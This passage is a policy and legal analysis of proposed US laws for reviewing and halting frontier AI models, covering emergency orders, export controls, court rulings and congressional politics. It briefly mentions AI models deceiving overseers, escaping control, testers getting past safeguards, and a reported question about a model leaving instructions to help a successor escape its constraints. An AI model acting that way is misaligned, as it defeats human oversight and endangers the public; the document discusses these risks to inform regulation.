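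Anthropic's approach would protect a company better, and it need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when lives are at stake. Its weakness is that a judge without technical expertise would have to decide quickly between government testers and company engineers who disagree about what a model can do. The CAISI researchers who tested Fable's safeguards could be useful witnesses if the government let them testify.

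The AI Kill Switch Act would go much further in the other direction by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas gaining support in both parties. To use this power well, the department's cyber agency would need much better access to frontier models than it had to Mythos.

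Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who co-sponsored the Senate bill to codify CAISI, published a framework in October.

### Review and licensing before release

An emergency power to stop a model is of little use if officials do not know what the model can do. The American AI Security Act, Gottheimer's bill for NSA reviews, would give the NSA 30 or 60 days before each release to find out. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

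The deadline protects companies from a slow or understaffed government, but it could also let a company release a model just because the reviewers were busy. The NSA might respond by extending every review to 60 days, or by sending a long list of cautious recommendations just before the deadline.

ControlAI, a campaign group founded in London, favours licensing. A developer would need permission before it trained a very powerful model. If the regulator did not answer, the developer would have to wait, so the risk of delay would fall on the company instead of the public. Licensing is safer if the regulator is competent, but it does much more harm if not. A regulator that feared blame for approving a bad model would have little reason to hurry, even when the model was harmless or could help hospitals and engineers.

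### A dangerous model ten days before release

An invented case shows how much the choice of law could matter. Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a model on 30 June. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations and is large enough to fall under every tier of the FRONTIER Act. On 20 June its testers discover that the model can find unknown flaws in the software that controls power grids, and can write working attacks on them without human help. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and it has not escaped from its test environment. Assume also that each law is in force, with its rules written and staff in place.

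#### Under the FRONTIER Act

Larkfield would probably not have to report its discovery within 72 hours. The bill defines a critical safety incident as theft of or tampering with a model's weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or deception by the model that materially raises catastrophic risk. A dangerous ability found in a test is none of these. The June draft also counted a failure of a model's safeguards, so it would have required a report if the testers had got past them, but the July bill dropped that item.

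The company would have to follow its own safety framework when deciding whether to release the model. It would also have to publish its risk assessment, with permitted redactions, but could do so on the day of release. If it told nobody before then, the government would be most likely to hear about the danger from Larkfield's licensed auditor.

If the auditor asks for the test results and decides on 22 June that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must refer the matter to the commerce secretary by 25 June. If the secretary serves a provisional order on 27 June, the order blocks the release and can last until 11 August. The secretary could instead write a narrower order that lets power companies use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems but keeps it from everyone else.

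The auditor might instead decide that the danger is serious but not imminent. It would then have seven days, until 29 June, to send a report withdrawing its earlier approval of Larkfield's safeguards. Larkfield would have a week, until 6 July, to reply to the auditor. It would have until 20 July to answer the government, by which time the model would have been on sale for nearly three weeks.

#### Under the American AI Security Act

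The NSA would already have the model. Larkfield would have had to hand it over by 31 May to release it on 30 June, so on 20 June the agency's testers would be two-thirds of the way through their review. They might have found the problem before Larkfield did, since hacking is the NSA's strongest area. The agency could extend its review to 30 July and recommend, for example, that Larkfield block attacks on industrial software and warn the makers of the faulty programs. Larkfield would generally have to comply before releasing the model.

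This bill handles the case better than the FRONTIER Act because officials can demand a fix without first finding that a catastrophe is imminent. The bill requires Larkfield to share its own safety tests, but the result would depend on how fully it did so. If the testers missed the ability and Larkfield did not disclose it, the model would go on sale as planned.

#### Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

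Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could examine Larkfield's code, training data and model weights, so it would probably learn more about the model than the Commerce Department would under the FRONTIER Act. But the bill does not require a model to pass its tests, so if Larkfield cooperated, it could release the model on 30 June even if government scientists had warned the company about it.

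| Bill | How officials would probably find out | What they could do | If they did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Referral from the licensed auditor | Suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days, then renew | Release on 30 June |
| American AI Security Act | Their own tests, or Larkfield's | Extend the review to 30 July and require fixes | Release on 30 June |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Their own tests | Report the danger to Larkfield | Release on 30 June, if Larkfield had complied |

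In all three cases, Larkfield could release the model if officials did nothing. Under ControlAI's scheme the regulator would have considered the model before training began, although it might not have guessed then that the model would learn to attack power grids.

The ranking changes if Larkfield uses the model only to write its own software. The NSA review would never start, because the American AI Security Act applies before a release. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so the auditor could still raise the alarm and the commerce secretary could still order Larkfield to switch the model off. The FRONTIER Act would also be more useful if the testers made their discovery ten days after the release, because the NSA's review would be over until Larkfield substantially modified the model.

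## What legal limits would a US statute have to meet?

An American committee could try to rely on existing powers, such as the export law that the Commerce Department used against Fable, but these leave gaps that only a new statute could fill. That statute would have to survive legal challenges, and the Supreme Court has changed many of the rules for federal agencies since 2022.

### What the executive can already do

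#### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the commerce secretary broad power over exports. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), the secretary may list controlled items, list foreign persons and uses that threaten national security, and restrict exports. The department's regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

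The department can act quickly against one company by sending an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and usually in secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that chip companies fairly often get such letters about particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic was the first to cover every foreign person in the world. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

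Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds that the department cited for the controls. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

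Neither clearly covers a chatbot. A customer abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

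Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

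Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal theory plausible. He thinks the power fits model weights best, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would mostly affect a developer's foreign employees, including some who might fix the fault, and would not affect ordinary customers.

No court has decided the question. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June and dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A future challenger would be limited mainly to constitutional claims and claims that the department plainly exceeded its powers, because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the usual law on judicial review.

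Even a lawful export control restricts only foreigners' access to a model. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that could check its users' nationality could still sell the same model to Americans at home, and its American staff could keep using an unreleased one. The law also does not require a technical review. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none had to.

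Sanctions law covers some foreign use of cloud services, but its exception for "informational materials" might include a model's answers. Sanctions law also would not help with a danger to the public inside the United States.

#### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title VII lets the government gather information, and was the basis for President Biden's reporting rule for AI developers.

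In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Anthropic's model without the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, writes that the act's broad wording could allow the government to demand the same model on different terms. In his reading, the act does not clearly permit an order to retrain the model, which looks more like ordering a product the company does not make.

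Both demands would have given the government a model with fewer safeguards. A review committee usually wants to keep a dangerous model away from other people. The closest power in the act lets the president allocate materials and services on conditions the president chooses, but presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War. The information power in Title VII is more promising, because the government could use it to make developers hand over test results without a new statute.

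The Defense Production Act would be an unreliable legal basis, though, because most of it expires unless Congress renews it. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives the expiry date as 30 September 2026. A draft spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension, which presumably passed, since President Trump invoked the act for fuel production in October (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). The stopgap spending law itself runs only to 11 December.

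#### Buying power

The government can also set terms for the AI it buys. It could refuse to buy any model that CAISI had not tested, but that rule would bind only companies that wanted federal customers.

Buyers can weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days, which conflicted with Anthropic's terms. The government then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Lawfare argues that the label exceeded the statute and that the required findings do not hold up. MeriTalk reports that courts have disagreed so far, and that the federal appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions.

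These powers may be most useful as threats. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the voluntary review under the June order as backed by the possibility of immediate export controls. But a threat provides neither a standard for judging a model nor a way to appeal.

### How much the courts have settled

A new statute could provide both. The Constitution and older statutes limit what that statute could do, but Congress can change only the older statutes by ordinary law.

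| Subject | Leading authority | Settled | Disputed, or untested for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague powers | *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022); *Loper Bright* (2024) | Major powers need clear words, and judges interpret them | Whether older laws cover model releases |
| Independence | *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) | The president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will | Whether Congress can protect the head of a testing centre |
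| Fines | *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024); *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) | An agency may propose a fine if a jury can decide the case afresh | Whether every AI fine needs a jury |
| Speech | *Zauderer* (1985); *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) | Government can require plain facts in advertising | Published risk assessments; licences to release weights |
| Inspection | *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) | Most businesses can insist on a warrant | Whether AI counts as a closely regulated industry |
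| Trade secrets | *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) | Secrets can be property | What compensation a leaked model would require |
| Outside experts | Federal Advisory Committee Act (1972) | Congress can grant exemptions | Little |

### Vague grants of power

In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a little-known section of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that Congress had not given the agency that power. Under the Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of great economic and political significance.

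Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, herring fishermen objected to paying for government observers on their boats. In deciding the case, the Court ended a forty-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

Together, the rulings make it risky to base an AI licensing scheme on an old law about steel or semiconductors. Rozenshtein makes this argument about the Defense Production Act and notes that the Supreme Court recently used the major questions doctrine against the administration's tariffs. The president had defended those tariffs as a response to national emergencies, so calling AI an emergency would probably not make up for a weak statute.

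To satisfy *West Virginia*, Congress should state in the statute that a named official may delay, restrict or halt a model. *Loper Bright* makes the definitions more important. If a bill said only "catastrophic risk", a judge would decide what that meant, perhaps years after the officials had acted. The FRONTIER Act's list of causes and its figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion leave much less to argue about. On technical questions, such as whether a model can write a working cyberattack, judges would still give considerable weight to the government's findings if the evidence supported them.

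A precise list can omit a danger that nobody has thought of, and a computing threshold can go out of date. Congress can let officials update both. It must give them a principle to follow, but the Court has rarely found one too vague, and in 2025 it upheld a broadly worded scheme of telephone subsidies. A bill could therefore let the secretary add a risk of comparable severity, or lower the computing threshold when smaller models show a listed ability. Such additions could lapse after two years unless Congress enacted them. The law would then respond to new dangers faster than if Congress had to act each time, though developers could challenge every addition in court.

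### Independence from the president

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder to create an independent agency, which had looked like the best host for a committee that could block a release.

The old rule came from *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Roosevelt had dismissed a member of the FTC over policy, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court upheld the law, and Congress later protected the members of dozens of other agencies in the same way. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, another case about a dismissed FTC commissioner, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three.

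The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority's test: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power." An AI committee that wrote binding rules, judged violations or sued developers would almost certainly meet that test.

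The Federal Reserve kept its protection against removal, at least for now. The Congressional Research Service reads *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, as upholding that protection because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. On either reading, a new AI agency would have no comparable history, so proposals to model one on the Federal Reserve face serious legal problems.

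The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect officials who work under a department head, such as the director of CAISI, from removal. It also did not say exactly where executive power ends. A centre that tests models with the developer's consent and publishes the results enforces nothing against anyone, so its director may have a better claim to protection than a regulator would. This is a problem for supporters of a strong committee, because giving it more power would limit how independent Congress can make it.

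#### Substitutes for job security

Fixed terms are still lawful, and staggering them keeps the seats from all falling vacant at once. But a seven-year term offers little protection if the president can dismiss a member partway through it.

Congress can also require Senate approval of members, a quorum, or more than a bare majority for decisions. If a five-member board has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to act, at least one member of the other party must agree. But that rule could delay an urgent halt, and a president could disable the board by dismissing enough members. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, which left it without a quorum. A sensible compromise would let one official order a short halt and require four votes to extend it.

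Attaching duties to the decision may be more effective than protecting the person who makes it. Congress could forbid the secretary to impose or lift a restriction without publishing the testers' assessment, with secrets removed. A president could still replace the chief tester, but the replacement would have to put a technical opinion in writing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Publication would take time, so an emergency order would need an exception of a few days.

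Anthropic's draft bill proposes court-ordered halts, which offer a different kind of independence because the president cannot dismiss a federal judge. But government lawyers would have to request the order, and the president directs them, so the courts would not constrain an administration that preferred to leave a dangerous model on sale.

Funding rules have a similar weakness. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws money from the Federal Reserve instead of waiting for a yearly appropriation. Congress could give an AI committee a standing fund, or fees from developers, though it would lose some control over the committee. A standing fund would protect the committee from Congress better than from its own leaders, who could decline to use it. In early 2025 the bureau's acting head told the Federal Reserve that he needed no money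 for the next quarter.

### Fines without a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most civil cases that resemble the old common-law suits for money. The Securities and Exchange Commission used an in-house proceeding to fine George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury, mainly because a fine is meant to punish.

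On 4 June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*, the Court voted eight to one to let the Federal Communications Commission keep its system of fines, after *Jarkesy* had seemed to put fines across the government at risk. The commission had ordered four telephone companies to pay nearly $200 million in total over the sale of customers' location data, but such orders are not binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then prove the whole case to a jury, which owes the commission's findings no deference.

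The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) identifies protections that an AI bill should copy. Before the verdict, a company should face no penalty for refusing to pay a fine and owe no interest on it, and the agency should not use the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* adds that the Court relied partly on the statute's explicit right to a jury, so an AI bill should include one too.

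A committee could therefore investigate a developer that hid an incident, hold a hearing and propose a fine, but collecting the fine might take years. In the location-data case, news reports exposed the misuse in 2018, the commission issued its orders in 2024, and the companies lost their constitutional challenge in 2026. The Justice Department might also decline to sue to collect the fine. Congress could let the committee use its own lawyers, although after *Slaughter* the president could presumably direct them as well.

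Some fines may not need a jury. The Supreme Court recognises exceptions for subjects such as immigration and foreign commerce, and has sometimes allowed them for duties with no common-law equivalent. A duty to report loss of control over a model within 72 hours might qualify, but nobody has tested that, so the cautious choice is to provide for a jury.

The jury rule need not slow an emergency halt, because judges sitting without juries could traditionally order people to stop doing something. They could also order wrongdoers to give up illegal profits. In *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided the same day in June, the Court held that an order to give up profits depends on what the wrongdoer gained, even if nobody can show a financial loss (JURIST, *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings*, 2026). If Congress authorised the remedy, a judge could take the revenue from an unlawfully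 released model before the model had hurt anyone.

### Compelled disclosure and speech

Most American AI bills rely on disclosure, which can raise First Amendment problems. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require advertisers to include plain, uncontroversial facts, but it has much less freedom to make people express opinions. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state services, including abortion.

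In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states applied this to technology companies, again in California. It found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech, or make online services assess in writing how they might harm children. A law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks for frontier models might face the same objection, because those frameworks also contain judgements about risk. The government could answer that whether a model helps someone make nerve gas is closer to a fact than whether a post is hateful, and that developers write the frameworks themselves. This answer seems right, but no appeals court appears to have accepted it for a frontier AI law.

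Early rulings on AI have mostly concerned other subjects. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech. In August a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material, on free-speech grounds. In December xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it compels speech and takes trade secrets.

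Scholars also disagree about whether training a model is itself expression. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) recognised that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected, but Rozenshtein notes that several justices doubted how far that protection extends. If training is editorial judgement, an order to change a model's behaviour is harder to defend.

A rule requiring permission to publish open weights would be open to challenge under the First Amendment. A developer would cite a 1999 case in which an appeals court held that the government could not require a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, to get an export licence before publishing encryption code. But the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. Weights also differ from code that people read and discuss, because almost nobody can learn anything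 by reading them.

A careful bill would require disclosure of facts, such as test results, incidents and the computing used. The sensitive ones would go to the government instead of the public, so outside researchers would see less. The bill would also regulate conduct directly, for example by requiring a secure test environment. If it displaces state disclosure laws, it should restore them if a court strikes down the federal ones.

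### Inspection and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing business turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled for the owner. An inspector can get a warrant by showing that a neutral inspection plan covers the business, even without evidence of a crime.

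Inspectors need no warrant in some industries that have a long history of close regulation. In 2015 the Supreme Court named only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI has almost no regulatory history, so Congress should assume that developers can insist on a warrant. If officials feared that a company would delete logs, a bill could let them get a warrant without warning it. For ordinary document demands, the bill should let the company object to a judge before any penalty applies. Getting a warrant would delay officials by hours, and an objection would delay them by perhaps weeks.

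Inspectors must protect the information they obtain. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned health and safety data that pesticide makers gave to the EPA. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising secrecy. The government owed nothing for data submitted when the law already allowed its disclosure.

An AI statute should therefore state in advance what the committee will publish, and promise secrecy for weights, training methods and other details that competitors could use. Compensation could not undo the theft of a model's weights. A separate law makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authority, so if Congress wants the committee to share them with allied bodies such as Britain's AISI, the bill must expressly authorise it. Strict secrecy would make developers more willing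 to cooperate, but would leave the public relying on summaries.

### Outside experts

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 usually applies when an agency asks a group for advice and any member is not a federal employee. The group needs a charter and a balanced membership. It must normally announce its meetings 15 days ahead, open them to the public and make its papers available. It expires after two years unless someone renews it.

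These rules suit a panel that writes yearly reports much better than a group that must advise on a dangerous model by the next morning. An agency can close the parts of a meeting that deal with classified information or trade secrets, and can give shorter notice in exceptional cases, but it has to justify both.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover a group whose members are all federal officials, as the four named members of the Super Intelligence Force are. In a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, the appeals court in Washington held that outsiders can attend such a group's meetings without bringing it under the act, provided they have no vote or veto. The Force can therefore consult AI executives in private, even though the act was meant to expose that kind of influence.

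This limit comes from a statute, so Congress can exempt a committee from it. The Department of Homeland Security used an older statutory power to exempt the Cyber Safety Review Board. An exemption speeds up meetings but removes the requirement for balanced membership, so a bill should at least make the committee publish its members' names and financial interests.

Alternatively, the committee could hire experts as temporary federal employees for up to 130 days a year. It could consult them at short notice and show them secret material once they had clearance. The criminal law on conflicts of interest would apply to them, so a researcher with shares in Anthropic would have to sell the shares or get a waiver before reviewing its model.

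## Why has Congress not yet passed such a law?

A well-drafted bill could meet most of these legal limits, but as of 4 December 2026 no bill to codify CAISI, require reviews or let officials halt a dangerous model had become law. Any that have not passed before the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Late additions would most likely go into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for decades, so members like to attach other measures to it. The House version, passed on 22 July, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents, but only within the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December. They had agreed to include three bills that would restrict sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment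 to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Neither the incident programme nor the chip bills would create a body to review frontier models.

### Pre-emption as the price of a deal

A company that must already obey California's and New York's AI laws gains little from a third set of rules. Industry groups and the White House therefore want any federal law to replace state laws. Most Democrats, and quite a few Republicans in state government, will not give them up for a federal law that may be weaker.

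The White House first tried to displace state laws without offering much in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, negotiators left out of the defence bill a similar measure that President Trump supported, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*. Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws days later.

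The executive order could not repeal state laws, so it put pressure on the states instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican's frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

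Under the June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, developers would accept federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year ban on states enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would keep their laws on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the national version.

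Few people liked the trade. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the existing floor into a federal ceiling, and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Two hundred and three state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. Industry and labour groups had their own objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Transformer judged that the pre-emption clause "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress.

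The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would displace state rules on fewer subjects. Trahan's November revision would displace only state rules weaker than the federal ones, and her Republican co-author has not accepted it. Obernolte wants uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A federal minimum that left stronger state rules in place would satisfy many of the draft's critics, but it would also remove industry's main reason to support the bill.

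#### How bad is the patchwork?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

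The association's president, Matt Schruers, made a better case at a panel on 1 December, described in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some states require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they can use to do so. Small businesses may find such conflicts especially expensive. But the FRONTIER Act covers only frontier developers, few of which are small. The state laws that apply to frontier developers are also fairly similar so far.

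A federal floor would still cause some confusion, because someone would have to decide which state laws are stronger than the federal one. Suppose a state required an audit every three months by any auditor the company chose, while federal law required one every six months by a licensed auditor. It is hard to say which rule protects the public better, and a court might take years to decide.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, suggested on the same panel that Congress copy the strongest state protections into federal law. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law under the ordinary rules of pre-emption. This is probably the most promising compromise, since good federal rules would give states less reason to add their own. Some Republicans may also accept stronger duties for developers in exchange for pre-emption.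 A framework from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would require large developers to manage catastrophic risks and report regularly to Homeland Security, and would displace state laws on the same subject.

### The $20 million ceiling

House budget rules explain why the CAISI bill would change so little, though not why it has yet to pass. According to Transformer, a procedural rule stops House bills from authorising more money for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. CAISI's ceiling is $20 million. When the House science committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act in June, supporters wanted an amount closer to the $100 million in the Obernolte-Trahan draft, but the rule blocked them.

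Such a rule sensibly keeps committees from promising money that the appropriators have no plan to provide. But it also prevents the members who know most about CAISI from putting its real needs into the bill. The ceiling is less than a quarter of the $84 million the Institute for Progress thinks the centre needs. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly its present work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

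This obstacle should be the easiest to remove. The Senate does not have to follow House rules, and each new House adopts its own, so the Democratic majority could raise or waive the ceiling in January.

### Who in Congress is responsible for AI?

Congress does most of its work in standing committees, permanent panels that each cover certain subjects. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains that a chair controls the committee's hearings and decides which bills get a vote. An AI bill can fall under several committees. The FRONTIER Act, for example, gives the Commerce Department new powers and creates prison sentences, and different committees normally handle these two subjects. Each committee with jurisdiction over a bill can delay or rewrite it. The CAISI bill faced fewer obstacles in June, probably because the science committee already oversees NIST and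 the bill gave nobody new power over companies.

Several senators want a new committee to bring the work together. In September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee, a panel set up for a particular subject and often temporary (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, pressed the idea on the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He wanted a committee with enough power and resources to keep up with AI, though it would "complement" the existing ones. He also wrote that it would help make Democrats the party Americans trust on AI.

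Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of House and Senate members. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own scientific advice until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so reviving it would mostly require funding.

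Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press report. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the proposed select committee. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, write that some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions. Van Hollen lost to Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said whether he supports the Senate proposal.

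The chairs are defending their own power, but they also have a reasonable argument. If the new committee could not send its bills to the full chamber, the chairs would still decide what happened to those bills. If it could, it would take work away from staff who already know the subject.

#### What a congressional committee could add

The president cannot dismiss members of Congress or stop them from publishing a report. That protection would have been useful in 2026, when the administration removed CAISI's director and blocked its publications. The Senate can also create a select committee by its own resolution, which the president cannot veto.

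A committee with subpoena power can make company executives testify under oath. House Democrats wanted AI chief executives to do this in August, and sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether one of its models had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as the minority party, they needed the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange the testimony. In January, Democratic chairs of existing committees will have subpoena power, so a new committee would mainly add staff who work on AI full time. It could ask officials why they took Fable offline, although it might struggle to make them answer. It could not test a model without outside help or order a company to withdraw one.

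The 1946 law that created the Atomic Energy Commission also set up a specialised committee in Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could send bills to both chambers. Its members became experts, but many also came to promote the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. A joint committee on AI would need sceptics of the AI industry as well as members who understand it.

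It would also need to meet in public. When Schumer last led the majority, he organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" in which senators met technology executives and other guests. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the secrecy helped cause the bills that followed to fail, because neither the press nor the public understood why they were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Both explanations may be partly right, though many bills also fail after public hearings.

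### Would binding rules hand the lead to China?

AP reports that President Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and to the American stock market. In his December 2025 order, he said that American dominance in AI depends on a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Mintz's *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (2026)).

The argument is serious. AI may bring large military and economic advantages, and the American lead is short. AISI estimated that in hacking skills, American models were four to seven months ahead of the best downloadable Chinese models. An American statute would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. If a Chinese company took the lead, the world's most capable models would come from a country where American testers have no legal rights, so even people who care mainly about safety have a reason to want American companies ahead.

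How much a law would slow companies down depends on its design. A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of a lead of that size, and a 60-day review up to half. That delay is significant, but it would not add up with every model, because a company can train the next one while the government reviews the last. Requiring a licence before training could cause a much longer delay, while a duty to report incidents would cause almost none.

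Companies can also face delays without a statute. In June the administration used export law to take Fable off the market for nearly three weeks. A statute with deadlines and a right to a hearing might delay a company less than a surprise order would.

Senator John Hickenlooper wants to race China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). Senator Maria Cantwell, the expected chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes a secure emergency channel with China for serious AI incidents (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). An AI system that escaped control could harm both countries, whichever built it.

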